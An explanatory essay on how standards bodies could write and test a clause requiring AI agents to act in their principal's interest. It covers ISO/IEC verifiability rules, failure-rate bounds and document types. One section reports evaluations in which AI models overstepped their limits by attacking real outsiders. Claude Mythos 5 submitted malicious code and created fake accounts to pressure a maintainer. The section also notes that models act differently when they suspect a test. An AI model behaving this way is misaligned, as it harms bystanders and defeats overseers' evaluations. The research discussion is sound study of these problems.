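# How standards bodies handle AI alignment requirements that cannot yet be tested

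## How standards are written and how conformity with them is checked

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or activities, for repeated use by people who may never deal with each other. The usual definition also requires the document to rest on consensus and to be approved by a recognised body. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) repeats this definition from the vocabulary of the international standards bodies. Standards specify, for example, the thread of a screw, the pressure a water pipe must withstand and the format of a video file. Most are voluntary until a law or contract makes them binding.

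Standards bodies now also write documents for AI agents. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision for a person or organisation, called its principal. Engineers know how to write standards for how agents are built and how they connect to other systems, which covers much of what people want from them. People also want agents to behave in certain ways, such as serving the principal and not somebody else. A requirement on what an AI system tends to do, and for whom, is a behavioural alignment requirement. Many such requirements have no agreed test, yet laws, contracts and certificates may come to rely on the standards that contain them.

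### The four bodies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for communications technology, and ITU-T is its standards-writing arm. Governments are members, and companies and universities can join. Study groups write the standards, called Recommendations, which have no legal force unless a country adopts them into law. Most technical texts go through a fast procedure. A study group consents to a draft, members have a few weeks to comment, and the draft becomes a Recommendation if no substantial objection remains. Texts with consequences for regulation go through a slower procedure in which governments decide. ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), a framework for agents built on large pre-trained models, went through the fast procedure. Study Group 21 consented to it on 24 January 2025, and it was approved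 on 16 March. ITU-T also sets up focus groups, which prepare material for the study groups but cannot approve Recommendations.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 deals with artificial intelligence. The members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote. These bodies appoint experts to working groups, which write the drafts. The experts act in a personal capacity, not as delegates. The main product is the International Standard. A committee can also publish a Technical Specification when there is not yet enough agreement for a full standard, or a Technical Report, which contains information but no requirements.

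The Directives that govern the technical work (ISO/IEC, 2026) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether it exists, and they must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but objectors have no veto.

Formal votes come afterwards. A draft passes if two thirds of the votes from the committee's active members (the "P-members") are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. If 30 P-members vote and split 20 to 10, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second, because a third of the votes are negative. Countries outside the active membership can also vote, and the draft would pass if at least ten of them voted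 in favour. A minority can therefore stop a draft, but it has to be fairly large and give technical reasons. If the final draft fails, the committee can submit a modified version, cancel the project or publish a Technical Specification instead.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and countries have no votes in it. A working group drafts the text, and a separate balloting group votes on it. The voters are individuals in some projects and organisations such as companies in others. At least three quarters of the balloting group must return a ballot, and at least three quarters of those who vote yes or no must vote yes. The IEEE's standards board then makes the final decision. IEEE publishes standards, recommended practices and guides, in descending order of strictness.

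Unlike the other three, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has no membership that votes on what it publishes. Its staff write a draft, invite public comment and issue the result. Its AI documents, of which the AI Risk Management Framework is the best known, are voluntary guidance. Companies can follow them in full or in part, and NIST does not certify that they have done so. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a notice of February 2026, NIST said it would support agent standards developed by industry, foster open-source protocols, advance research on the security and identity of agents, and publish its own guidelines.

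### Shall, should and may

The verbs in a standard determine how binding each provision is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims conformity must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still conform. "May" gives permission, while "can" states only that something is possible. KAN (2015), a German commission for occupational safety in standardisation, urged committees to choose among these forms carefully, because a poor choice leaves unintended room for interpretation and makes users uncertain.

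Standards contain both normative and informative text. Normative text contains the provisions, including requirements and recommendations. Informative text, which includes notes, examples and many annexes, helps readers understand or apply the provisions but is not binding. To impose a requirement, a committee must therefore put it in the normative text and use the word "shall".

For example, *Furniture* (2023), a standard for domestic tables from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), has a normative annex with tests of whether a table can trap fingers and an informative annex with a test of how far a table top sags. CATAS (2024), a testing laboratory, lists the limits for sagging and marks them "not normative". Under a load of 1.5 kilograms per square decimetre, a top made of wood-based panel should bend by no more than 1/250 of its span, or 4 millimetres over one metre. A manufacturer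 whose table bends by 10 millimetres over that span can still claim conformity, but could not if CEN had made the limit a normative requirement.

### A clause with its test

The stability clause for tables with drawers is an ordinary example of a testable requirement. Such a table "shall not overturn" when a stated force presses down near its front edge, so the result is either a pass or a fail. The tester loads the drawers with 0.2 kilograms per litre of space. She then opens one drawer in each vertical row across the full width of the table, choosing the combination most likely to make it tip. She opens drawers with stops fully and those without by two thirds of their length. She places a loading pad at the centre of the front, 50 millimetres from the edge, and applies the force, which CATAS gives as 200 newtons, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms. If a drawer or flap swings open and keeps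 the table from overturning, she holds it shut and repeats the test.

CEN has settled in advance most of the details that might lead two laboratories to different results. A conformance test is a defined procedure with a pass criterion, on which competent testers would reach the same verdict. Its numerical requirements usually reflect a concern about real use. For ordinary domestic tables, CATAS also lists a load of 100 kilograms applied ten times to the top. SATRA, another testing organisation, explains that this type of vertical load test simulates several people sitting or standing on the table, as might happen at a school play.

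The furniture standard also contains a much vaguer requirement. A table must be "so designed as to minimize the risk of injury to the user", which nobody could test on its own because it doesn't specify how to measure the risk or how low it must be. CEN therefore adds a list of conditions that satisfy the requirement. The edges and corners of the top that touch the user must be rounded or chamfered, and any others within reach must be free of burrs and sharp edges. A person can check these conditions by looking at the table and running a finger along its edges. The check covers only edges and corners, so a table that passes might still injure someone in a way the committee did not foresee.

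### Who checks, and how

Such checking is generally called conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, and distinguishes several activities that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

Testing means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of an object, as with the drawers and the loading pad. Inspection means examining the object and deciding whether it conforms. The inspector compares the object with the requirements if they are detailed but relies on professional judgement if they are general, which is why Carnahan and Phelps describe inspection as more subjective than testing. In an audit, the auditor collects records, statements and other information and evaluates how far they show that the requirements are fulfilled. The object of an audit is often a management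 system, meaning the way an organisation runs its work. The auditor of a furniture factory might check whether the firm tests its tables, keeps the results and follows up complaints, but would not need to test any tables herself.

These activities produce evidence, which somebody must then review before issuing a statement that the object meets the requirements. The statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity if the manufacturer issues it, and certification if an independent body does. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a web page for the general public, states that ISO does not certify anything itself, so a company that wants a certificate against an ISO standard must go to an outside certification body. An accreditation body examines the laboratory or certifier and attests that it is competent to carry out particular tasks. Accreditation is therefore evidence about the organization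 that does the checking, and only indirectly about the product.

ISO/IEC also classify assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider of the object assesses it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object. Second parties include purchasers, consumer organisations and the regulators who protect consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object. An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party assessment.

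The choice among the three depends largely on how much harm a mistake could do. According to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is generally used where the risk from a faulty product is low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with faulty products. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires testing by independent laboratories and also uses penalties and recalls.

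But independence cannot make up for a gap in the standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot tested against a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. However competent the laboratory, buyers cannot learn from the test whether the pot is electrically safe. Readers need similar care with a management system certificate, because it attests to how a company organises its work. They need to know which requirements any certificate covers before they can judge how useful it is to them.

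### The purchasing agent

NIST lists shopping for goods among the tasks of today's AI agents. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy a washing machine for no more than €600. The agent's provider charges the user a subscription fee and also earns a commission from some sellers when the agent buys from them. The agent finds two suitable machines. One costs €480, and its seller pays no commission. The other costs €520 and comes with a longer guarantee, and its seller pays the provider 5 per cent of the price, or €26. The agent buys the second machine.

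The user is the principal here, not the provider, although the provider designed the agent and has money at stake in the choice. The longer guarantee may have been worth €40 to this user, in which case the agent did well, or the commission may have swayed the agent's choice.

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for agents of this kind, and one member proposes the clause "the agent shall act in its principal's interest". This wording is illustrative and does not come from a published standard. Like the clause about tables, it contains a "shall", would appear in the normative part, and would have to be met by every provider that claimed conformity. Its appeal is obvious, since few people would trust their money to an agent that worked for the seller.

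CEN could test its clause by applying a force through a loading pad and checking for a visible result, but the committee has no equivalent of the pad, the force or the result. An untested clause is a provision in a standard for which no conformance test exists. Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, requirements must be verifiable, but many members want this one anyway, so the committee has to decide what to do with it.

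## Why "acts in its principal's interest" has no conformance test

The member who proposed the clause could cite similar wording in *Privacy Principles* (2025), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. Under these principles, a "user agent" (a browser or other program that deals with websites on a person's behalf) should align fully with the person using it and "operate exclusively in that person's interest".

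W3C sets out duties of protection, discretion, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty is the closest to the committee's clause. A loyal user agent puts its user ahead of everyone else, including the company that made it. An agent is disloyal if it processes data in a way that harms the user and benefits someone else, which W3C calls "self-dealing" when the agent itself benefits. Helping the user at the same time does not excuse this, so a purchasing agent that sold its user's search history would break the duty even if it also found her a good washing machine.

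W3C endorsed these principles after a long consensus process. It does not intend them to become a binding technical standard, according to *The World Wide Web Consortium publishes Privacy Principles*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE. The principles also deal mainly with personal data and offer little guidance on an agent's purchasing decisions, such as which washing machine to buy.

W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the consortium's Technical Architecture Group, is broader and covers AI systems that carry out actions for a user. It includes the sentence "A user agent must serve its user's interests over its implementer's interests", which is nearly the same as the committee's clause. But W3C has not endorsed the draft, and the group says it does not intend the draft's duties to stand alone as requirements. It wants the web community to discuss them and build them into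 the standards that user agents implement.

Parts of the draft are concrete enough to test. For example, a user agent must not obstruct users who want to switch to a competitor, so a tester could try to export bookmarks and passwords. The group also gives verdicts on particular cases. A browser fails in its duty of protection if it sends a shared identifying cookie to content embedded in unrelated sites, because engineers know how to prevent this. Revealing a stable IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, does not count as a failure because browsers cannot currently avoid it. A committee on purchasing agents would need to decide similar cases for its own field.

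### What became of IEEE's personal agent

IEEE took up a similar idea for AI in March 2017, when it authorised project P7006, *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017). The standard was to describe the technical elements of a personal AI whose inputs, rules and values the individual would control. DataEthics.EU's *IEEE New Standards Project*, an announcement from the organisation of the group's vice-chair, presents the agent as the individual's proxy in decisions that machines make with each other. Unlike with the committee's clause, a tester can check whether a user is able to set a rule, but control over the rules does not guarantee that the agent's choices are good for her.

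The organisers expected about 35 participants and planned a first ballot for December 2017 and a final submission for August 2018. IEEE's authorisation ran until the end of 2021. An old catalogue entry, StandICT.eu's *Personal Data AI Agent Working Group*, lists the project as "Under development", but it is unclear whether IEEE later published a standard or dropped the project.

Another IEEE project from 2017, on machine-readable privacy terms, did produce a standard, though it took more than eight years. IEEE approved the standard in November 2025 and published it in January 2026 as IEEE 7012. The standard requires records that an auditor can examine. This suggests that checkable subjects may be easier to standardize, but one pair of projects cannot show this.

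IEEE's newer agent projects focus on how people build and connect agents. The two-sentence scope of IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) covers a framework and technical requirements, but does not mention whose interest an agent should serve. In March 2026 IEEE (2026) authorised a project on trustworthy generative AI in enterprises that covers evaluation sets, logs and monitoring, but excludes "corrective agent behavior mechanisms". On the same day IEEE (2026) authorised a project on agent registries that will include conformance tests for the registries, but not systems for scoring trust. A finished standard can contain clauses that its scope does not mention, so it is unclear whether any ITU, ISO, IEEE or NIST text has a clause like the committee's.

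### Who the principal is

To test the clause, a committee would first have to decide who the principal is in each test case. This is easy when someone buys a washing machine for her own home with her own money. But suppose a small hotel subscribes to the agent, and its housekeeper uses it to order a washing machine. The housekeeper wants a quiet machine, the owner wants a cheap one, and the agent's provider earns more if the agent buys from a seller that pays commission.

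Many people would call the hotel the principal because it is paying. W3C starts instead from the person using the program, even when an employer owns the device. It accepts that employers can impose reasonable constraints, but expects developers to consider whether an administrator's request is reasonable. User agents should report a user's behaviour to an administrator only when necessary to enforce such constraints, and must make sure the user knows.

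The problem is harder when the user is a child. W3C asks user agents to balance a benevolent guardian's need to protect a child against the child's need for protection from a malicious guardian. An agent often can't reliably tell which kind of guardian is involved, and a tester would still have to decide what the agent should do.

A conformance test would therefore need to name the principal in every case and state how much weight the agent may give other people's wishes. The committee could define the principal as whoever holds the account, and testers would apply that definition consistently. But an agent could then pass while secretly reporting all the housekeeper's searches to the hotel.

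An agent could serve its principal by harming other people, for example by deceiving a seller or breaking into a competitor's system. A clause that mentions only the principal's interest does not forbid this. The committee would have to decide whether such behaviour violates this clause or should be covered by another.

### What counts as an interest

"Interest" can mean what the principal has instructed, what she prefers or what is good for her. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a particular machine for €590, and the agent finds that many owners report leaks after a year. If interest means instructions, the agent should buy the machine. If it means preferences, the agent should do what the user would choose if she knew about the leaks, which probably means asking her. If it means welfare, the agent may sometimes need to refuse even though she insists, for example because a leak would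 ruin her flat.

W3C draws on more than one of these meanings. It appeals to welfare when it says that putting people's interests first can involve protecting them from themselves, by preventing or slowing down a dangerous decision. When discussing autonomy, it favours systems that bring people closer to what they would have decided with unlimited time and intellectual ability. Those are idealised preferences, which no tester can observe.

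A test would need a different source of correct answers for each meaning. If "interest" means the user's instructions, the tester can compare the purchase with what the user wrote. If it means the user's preferences, she needs something like a ranking that the user made in advance, although people may change their minds once they see the products. If it means the user's welfare, she needs a panel of judges and a rule for settling their disagreements.

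Compliance with instructions is the easiest to test, but testing it would miss the problem that led to the clause. Both machines in the original example were within the user's €600 limit, so the agent followed its instructions whether or not the commission influenced its choice.

W3C's 2026 draft allows a loyal user agent to collect payment if the payment is fair and the user agreed to it beforehand. The subscription fee could easily meet these conditions. For the commission, a tester could check whether the provider disclosed it and whether the user agreed to it, but would need further criteria to decide whether it was fair.

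### Which situations count, and how many failures

A furniture tester can work out from a table's shape and weight which open drawers are most likely to make it tip. There is no similar way to find the combination of product, price, commission and wording most likely to make an agent favour the wrong seller. Some sellers will also write misleading descriptions. Others may plant hidden instructions, but separate tests for agent hijacking cover those.

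The committee would have to define the range of purchases the clause covers and say how testers should choose cases from it. It would also have to say which changes to the agent require a new test, because a provider can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

Read literally, "shall act in its principal's interest" allows no failures, so a single bad purchase in a million would violate it. No finite number of trials can show that an agent never fails. A workable test needs a maximum failure rate, and probably several for failures of different severity, because overpaying by €25 is much less serious than emptying the user's bank account.

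### A test for the purchasing agent

Suppose the committee makes the simplest choices it can. The principal is the user who holds the account, and her interest is the preferences she records before the agent starts. The test covers home appliances from a fixed catalogue, and the agent fails a trial if it buys an offer that ranks below another available one under those preferences.

In the washing machine example, say she values the longer guarantee at €15. The €520 machine costs €40 more than the €480 one, so she is €25 worse off if the agent buys it, and the agent fails the trial. A careful tester would then repeat the trial with the commission attached to the other machine. If the agent's choice switches with the commission, the commission probably caused the choice. If the agent buys the same machine again, it may be bad at valuing guarantees.

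Now suppose that a laboratory runs 1,000 independent trials and finds no failures. Let p be the probability that the agent fails any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record cannot rule out a small p, but it does count against values of p that would make such a record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out values for which the probability of a clean record is below 5 per cent. The upper bound on p is therefore the solution of

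(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3 per cent, or up to 3,000 bad purchases in a million. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show this. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent. The laboratory would need 300,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one bad purchase in 100,000. Engineers of ultra-reliable software have long faced the same problem.

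The same reasoning applies to real evaluations that find no failures. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is good news about the models, but on its own it can only set an upper limit on how often they would sabotage research, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

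The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the purchases people will make, and that the agent behaves the same way in the test as in use. Recent evidence gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Whether the trials resemble real use

A model can succeed at a task and then fail at a slightly different version of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built around an original question and close variants of it.

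The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to answer correctly and consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of families solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved consistently.

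A fall of this kind is partly arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only 89 per cent of the time. Likewise, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent for the purchasing agent may sound low to a laboratory, but a user who makes 100 purchases has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one bad one.

These results are limited evidence about agents. Kelly and colleagues chose original questions that at least one model in a panel of five had already got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. Each task is a single question and answer, none tests loyalty, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But the results do show that success on one version of a task is weak evidence of success on similar versions. A purchasing test with 1,000 tasks, each worded in one way, could miss failures that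 appear when users word their requests differently.

The test will also become less representative of real markets as new products and sales tactics appear after the committee has fixed its catalogue. Providers want to pass, so they have a reason to improve their agents on the catalogue's appliances first. The laboratory could then measure a failure rate that is accurate for the catalogue but much too low for everything else.

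### Whether the agent behaves the same when tested

The other assumption is peculiar to AI. A language model can sometimes detect from its instructions and surroundings that someone is testing it. This detection, called evaluation awareness, can change how the model behaves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, distinguishes capability tests from alignment evaluations in *Investigating models for misalignment*. A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. The institute calls alignment evaluations "still nascent".

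An incident in July 2026 gave UK AISI unusually detailed evidence about this. According to its *Incident Report*, researchers at the institute were testing the hacking skills of several models that had access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. They ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5.

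In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, though the model had described its targets as "personas" in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

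*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model behaved this way by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

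After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but after all 16 it still attacked in every run that Järviniemi and colleagues observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same inconsistency to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since only three models showed clear evidence of this inconsistency when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

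This undermines the easiest test of the purchasing agent, which is to ask it whether it would favour a seller that pays commission. The agent might say no, explain well why that would be wrong, and then favour such a seller anyway in the middle of a long shopping task.

Reading the agent's reasoning might not settle the matter either. Mythos 5 often concluded from bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who used such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, which they interpret as a form of motivated reasoning. A purchasing agent with the same habit could easily persuade itself that the longer guarantee was worth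 €40.

The researchers also built a larger evaluation of 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the main reason each model gave for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
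| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, which is more reassuring. But the newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5, were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the newer models' apparent improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from being better at spotting tests.

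Awareness can also bias the results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting back were fabricated. A model that treats the scenario as fake may do things it would not do to a real person, so the 32 per cent may be too high. Correcting for only one kind of awareness could therefore make a laboratory's estimate less accurate.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied a hacking contest, which is very different from shopping, and say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond it. They also relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why the models acted as they did. Their findings therefore do not show that purchasing agents cheat when nobody is watching. But the 3/n formula requires testers to know that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched. The institute's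 researchers could not establish this for the newest models, even with access to their full reasoning, and a commercial laboratory would probably have less information.

### From a benchmark to a conformance test

A benchmark for the committee's clause would give an agent a conflict of interest, in which a choice that is worse for the principal benefits the agent or the company behind it, and record how often the agent makes that choice. The AISI evaluations are similar. Souly and colleagues looked for agents that work against the laboratory they are supposed to be helping, which is a failure of loyalty, although no seller is paying for it. An agent can also be too eager on its principal's behalf. In the hacking study, the victims were outsiders, and Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete the task it had been given.

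Even a benchmark built around commissions would not be a conformance test until it had a pass mark. Researchers can usefully report that one model misbehaves in 8 per cent of runs and another in 1 per cent, but a certifier has to know whether 1 per cent is good enough. That depends on how much harm users will accept, which researchers cannot measure for them.

Different laboratories would also have to get the same result. Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated process to write their scenarios and another AI model, Opus 5, to run them. This is a sensible way to produce a large and varied set of tests, but a laboratory that used a different model might create more or less convincing situations and report a different rate for the same agent. A standard would have to specify the model and its instructions as exactly as CEN specifies the loading pad, and the standards body would have to find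 a replacement when the model's maker withdrew it.

Any competent laboratory must be able to follow the procedure in a standard, so the committee would normally publish the test. But providers could then train their agents on the published cases, and the agents might learn to recognise the test. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions. A committee could do the same and entrust the hidden cases to a few laboratories, but everyone else would then have to trust those laboratories' reports of what the agent had passed.

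## The rule that requirements must be verifiable, and what committees do with clauses that fail it

A majority vote is not enough for the purchasing-agent committee to keep the clause. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives covers procedure, such as votes and deadlines, and Part 2 covers how to write the text. Part 2 defines a requirement as an expression that "conveys objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled" and from which nobody who claims conformity may deviate. A sentence that uses "shall" but gives no checkable criteria does not meet this definition, even though it looks like a requirement.

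Clause 5.5 makes the definition a drafting rule: "Only those requirements that can be verified shall be included." Committees may not write "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", because such phrases are subjective. They may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test method can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A standard cannot require a table to last 30 years if the only way to check is to wait that long, but it can require the table to survive a set number of loadings. Committees also may not accept the manufacturer's guarantee instead, because guarantee conditions are commercial or contractual, not technical.

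Clause 5.5 has the same wording in the 2018 and 2021 editions of Part 2. The 2021 edition still seems to be current, since extracts from the new Part 1 published by the Japanese standards organisations JISC/JSA (2026) refer to "Part 2:2021".

Running a finger along the edge of a table to check for burrs counts as verification as long as different people would reach the same conclusion, so the rule does not require a laboratory test.

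Under a related rule, the performance principle, committees must, whenever possible, state what a product should achieve and not how to build it. In ISO/IEC's example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while a requirement that the table stay upright under a stated load is a performance requirement. Unlike the verifiability rule, this principle seems to favour the committee's clause, which names a result and leaves providers free to train their agents as they like. But ISO/IEC warn that specifying performance can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing, and in some fields they accept requirements on the manufacturing process instead.

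### The example clause under the rule

The phrase "in its principal's interest" is unverifiable, like "sufficiently strong", but it is harder to fix. A committee can fix "sufficiently strong" by adding a number, because engineers agree on what strength is and which units to measure it in. The purchasing-agent committee must first decide who the principal is and what counts as her interest. Only then can it set a maximum failure rate, which the clause needs because a requirement, by definition, permits no deviation.

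A laboratory can largely overcome the time limit by running trials in parallel. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials. At ten minutes each, a single agent would need 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, but a thousand copies would finish in about 50 hours. Scoring the trials and allowing for evaluation awareness are harder problems.

A provider might offer to refund the difference whenever its agent buys the worse machine. Some users would find this more useful than any certificate, but the committee could not put it in the standard in place of a requirement, because ISO/IEC keep contractual and legal requirements out of standards. For the same reason, the committee could not write that providers owe users a legal duty of loyalty. It also could not put the clause in the definition of a purchasing agent, because a definition may not contain a requirement.

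The narrow test for the purchasing agent, which uses recorded preferences, a fixed catalogue and a maximum failure rate, could satisfy clause 5.5. The rule therefore allows a committee to include a loyalty requirement, as long as it states which part of loyalty it can check and limits its claim to that part.

### Who enforces the rule

At ISO and IEC, the first person to check a draft against Part 2 works closely with the people who wrote it. Under rules in force since 5 October 2026, a project can have an editor who ensures that the draft conforms. If nobody is appointed, the project leader does this job, as ISO (2026) explained in a letter to its members.

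National bodies provide a more independent check. They can vote against a draft on technical grounds, and the inability to verify a requirement is a good one. But they need to object early. Once the final draft goes out for its vote, ISO/IEC accept no further technical changes and hold comments until the next review.

A vague clause is difficult to repair after publication. Testing laboratories and certification bodies can ask for a clarification, and the responsible group has four weeks to answer a request that it accepts, but the answer may not add to or change the normative content. If a laboratory asked how many bad purchases it takes to violate the clause, the group could not set a threshold that is missing from the standard. The committee would have to amend or revise the standard.

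ISO automatically cancels a new project that is not approved within 36 months, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. A committee that waits for researchers to develop a good test for loyalty could therefore lose its whole standard, including the parts that can already be tested.

IEEE and ITU-T do not appear to have an equally explicit rule. IEEE reserves mandatory requirements for the documents it calls standards, so a working group with a clause that cannot be checked can choose to write a recommended practice or a guide instead. IEEE staff edit the draft before the ballot, and a review committee later checks whether the working group followed the procedures. It is mostly up to the balloters to ask whether anyone could verify a given "shall".

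The standard foreword to ITU-T Recommendations also makes "shall" binding on anyone who claims compliance, but it contains nothing about verifiability. An untested clause would probably pass more easily at ITU-T than at ISO, unless a study group member objected.

### What ISO/IEC 17007 adds

ISO and IEC publish separate drafting guidance, ISO/IEC 17007, for documents that laboratories and certifiers will use to assess products. Its second edition appeared in February 2026. The guidance is for standards committees, regulators, purchasers, consumer groups and the owners of certification schemes. It distinguishes requirements on the product, methods for a particular activity such as testing, and rules for the assessment as a whole. One of its five principles is that assessment results should be comparable.

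ISO's 2016 brochure *Conformity assessment for standards writers* summarises the more detailed advice in the first edition. Writers should state requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, in wording that everyone will interpret the same way. A test method should cover the choice and preparation of samples, the equipment, the data to record, the limits for acceptance and rejection, and the acceptable uncertainty. For the purchasing agent, the samples would be shopping tasks, and the equipment would include the simulated shop and any AI model that plays the sellers. The committee would have to specify all of this before it could expect two laboratories to agree.

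The brochure also describes a neutrality principle, which the 2026 edition keeps. A committee must write its requirements so that the manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body could each assess conformity. It may describe a test but must not say who should carry it out.

This is a problem for hidden test cases, because a provider without them could not assess its own agent. The committee would have to put any arrangement for hidden cases into a separate document, or a separate part that can be applied independently, and get approval from the bodies that oversee conformity assessment at ISO and IEC. A product standard also may not make conformity depend on a quality management standard such as ISO 9001.

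People who assess conformity define requirements more loosely than people who draft ISO standards. In the final draft of the new edition, ISO/IEC define a "specified requirement" as a "need or expectation that is stated", which can be detailed or general. "The agent shall act in its principal's interest" meets that definition. An ISO committee could not properly publish this clause, but a company that runs its own certification scheme could adopt it and ask inspectors to use their professional judgement. The company would then be issuing certificates for a clause on which two inspectors might well disagree.

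### Dropping, softening or moving the clause

The simplest option is to leave the clause out. ISO/IEC accept that not every product characteristic can or needs to be standardised, but they expect a document to be complete within its scope, so the committee should also narrow the scope. A title such as "Spending limits and purchase records for shopping agents" would not imply that the agents are loyal. If the committee removed the clause but kept a title such as "Trustworthy shopping agents", many buyers would assume that somebody had checked whom the agent serves.

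The committee could instead change one word and write that the agent *should* act in its principal's interest. Clause 5.5 restricts only requirements, so a recommendation does not have to be verifiable. Members who fought for the clause keep it in the normative text, where conscientious providers will see it. But the providers it was aimed at, those whose agents favour sellers that pay commission, can disregard it and still claim conformity.

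The committee could also move the idea into informative text. The introduction could explain that the committee requires records of commissions because it wants agents to serve their principals. This would help readers interpret the requirements and remind a later committee of their purpose.

The committee could also put its home-appliance test in an informative annex, since ISO/IEC allow such annexes to contain optional requirements. Laboratories could try out the test and compare their results, and failing it would not stop a provider from claiming conformity. CEN treated the sagging of table tops in much the same way.

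### Choosing a different kind of document

Committees can also publish a different type of document. Besides the types already described, ISO and IEC have the Publicly Available Specification, which meets an urgent market need.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | None |
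| Technical Specification | Yes | Two thirds of P-members' votes | None |
| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | Simple majority of P-members' votes | Six years |
| Technical Report | No | Simple majority of P-members' votes | None |

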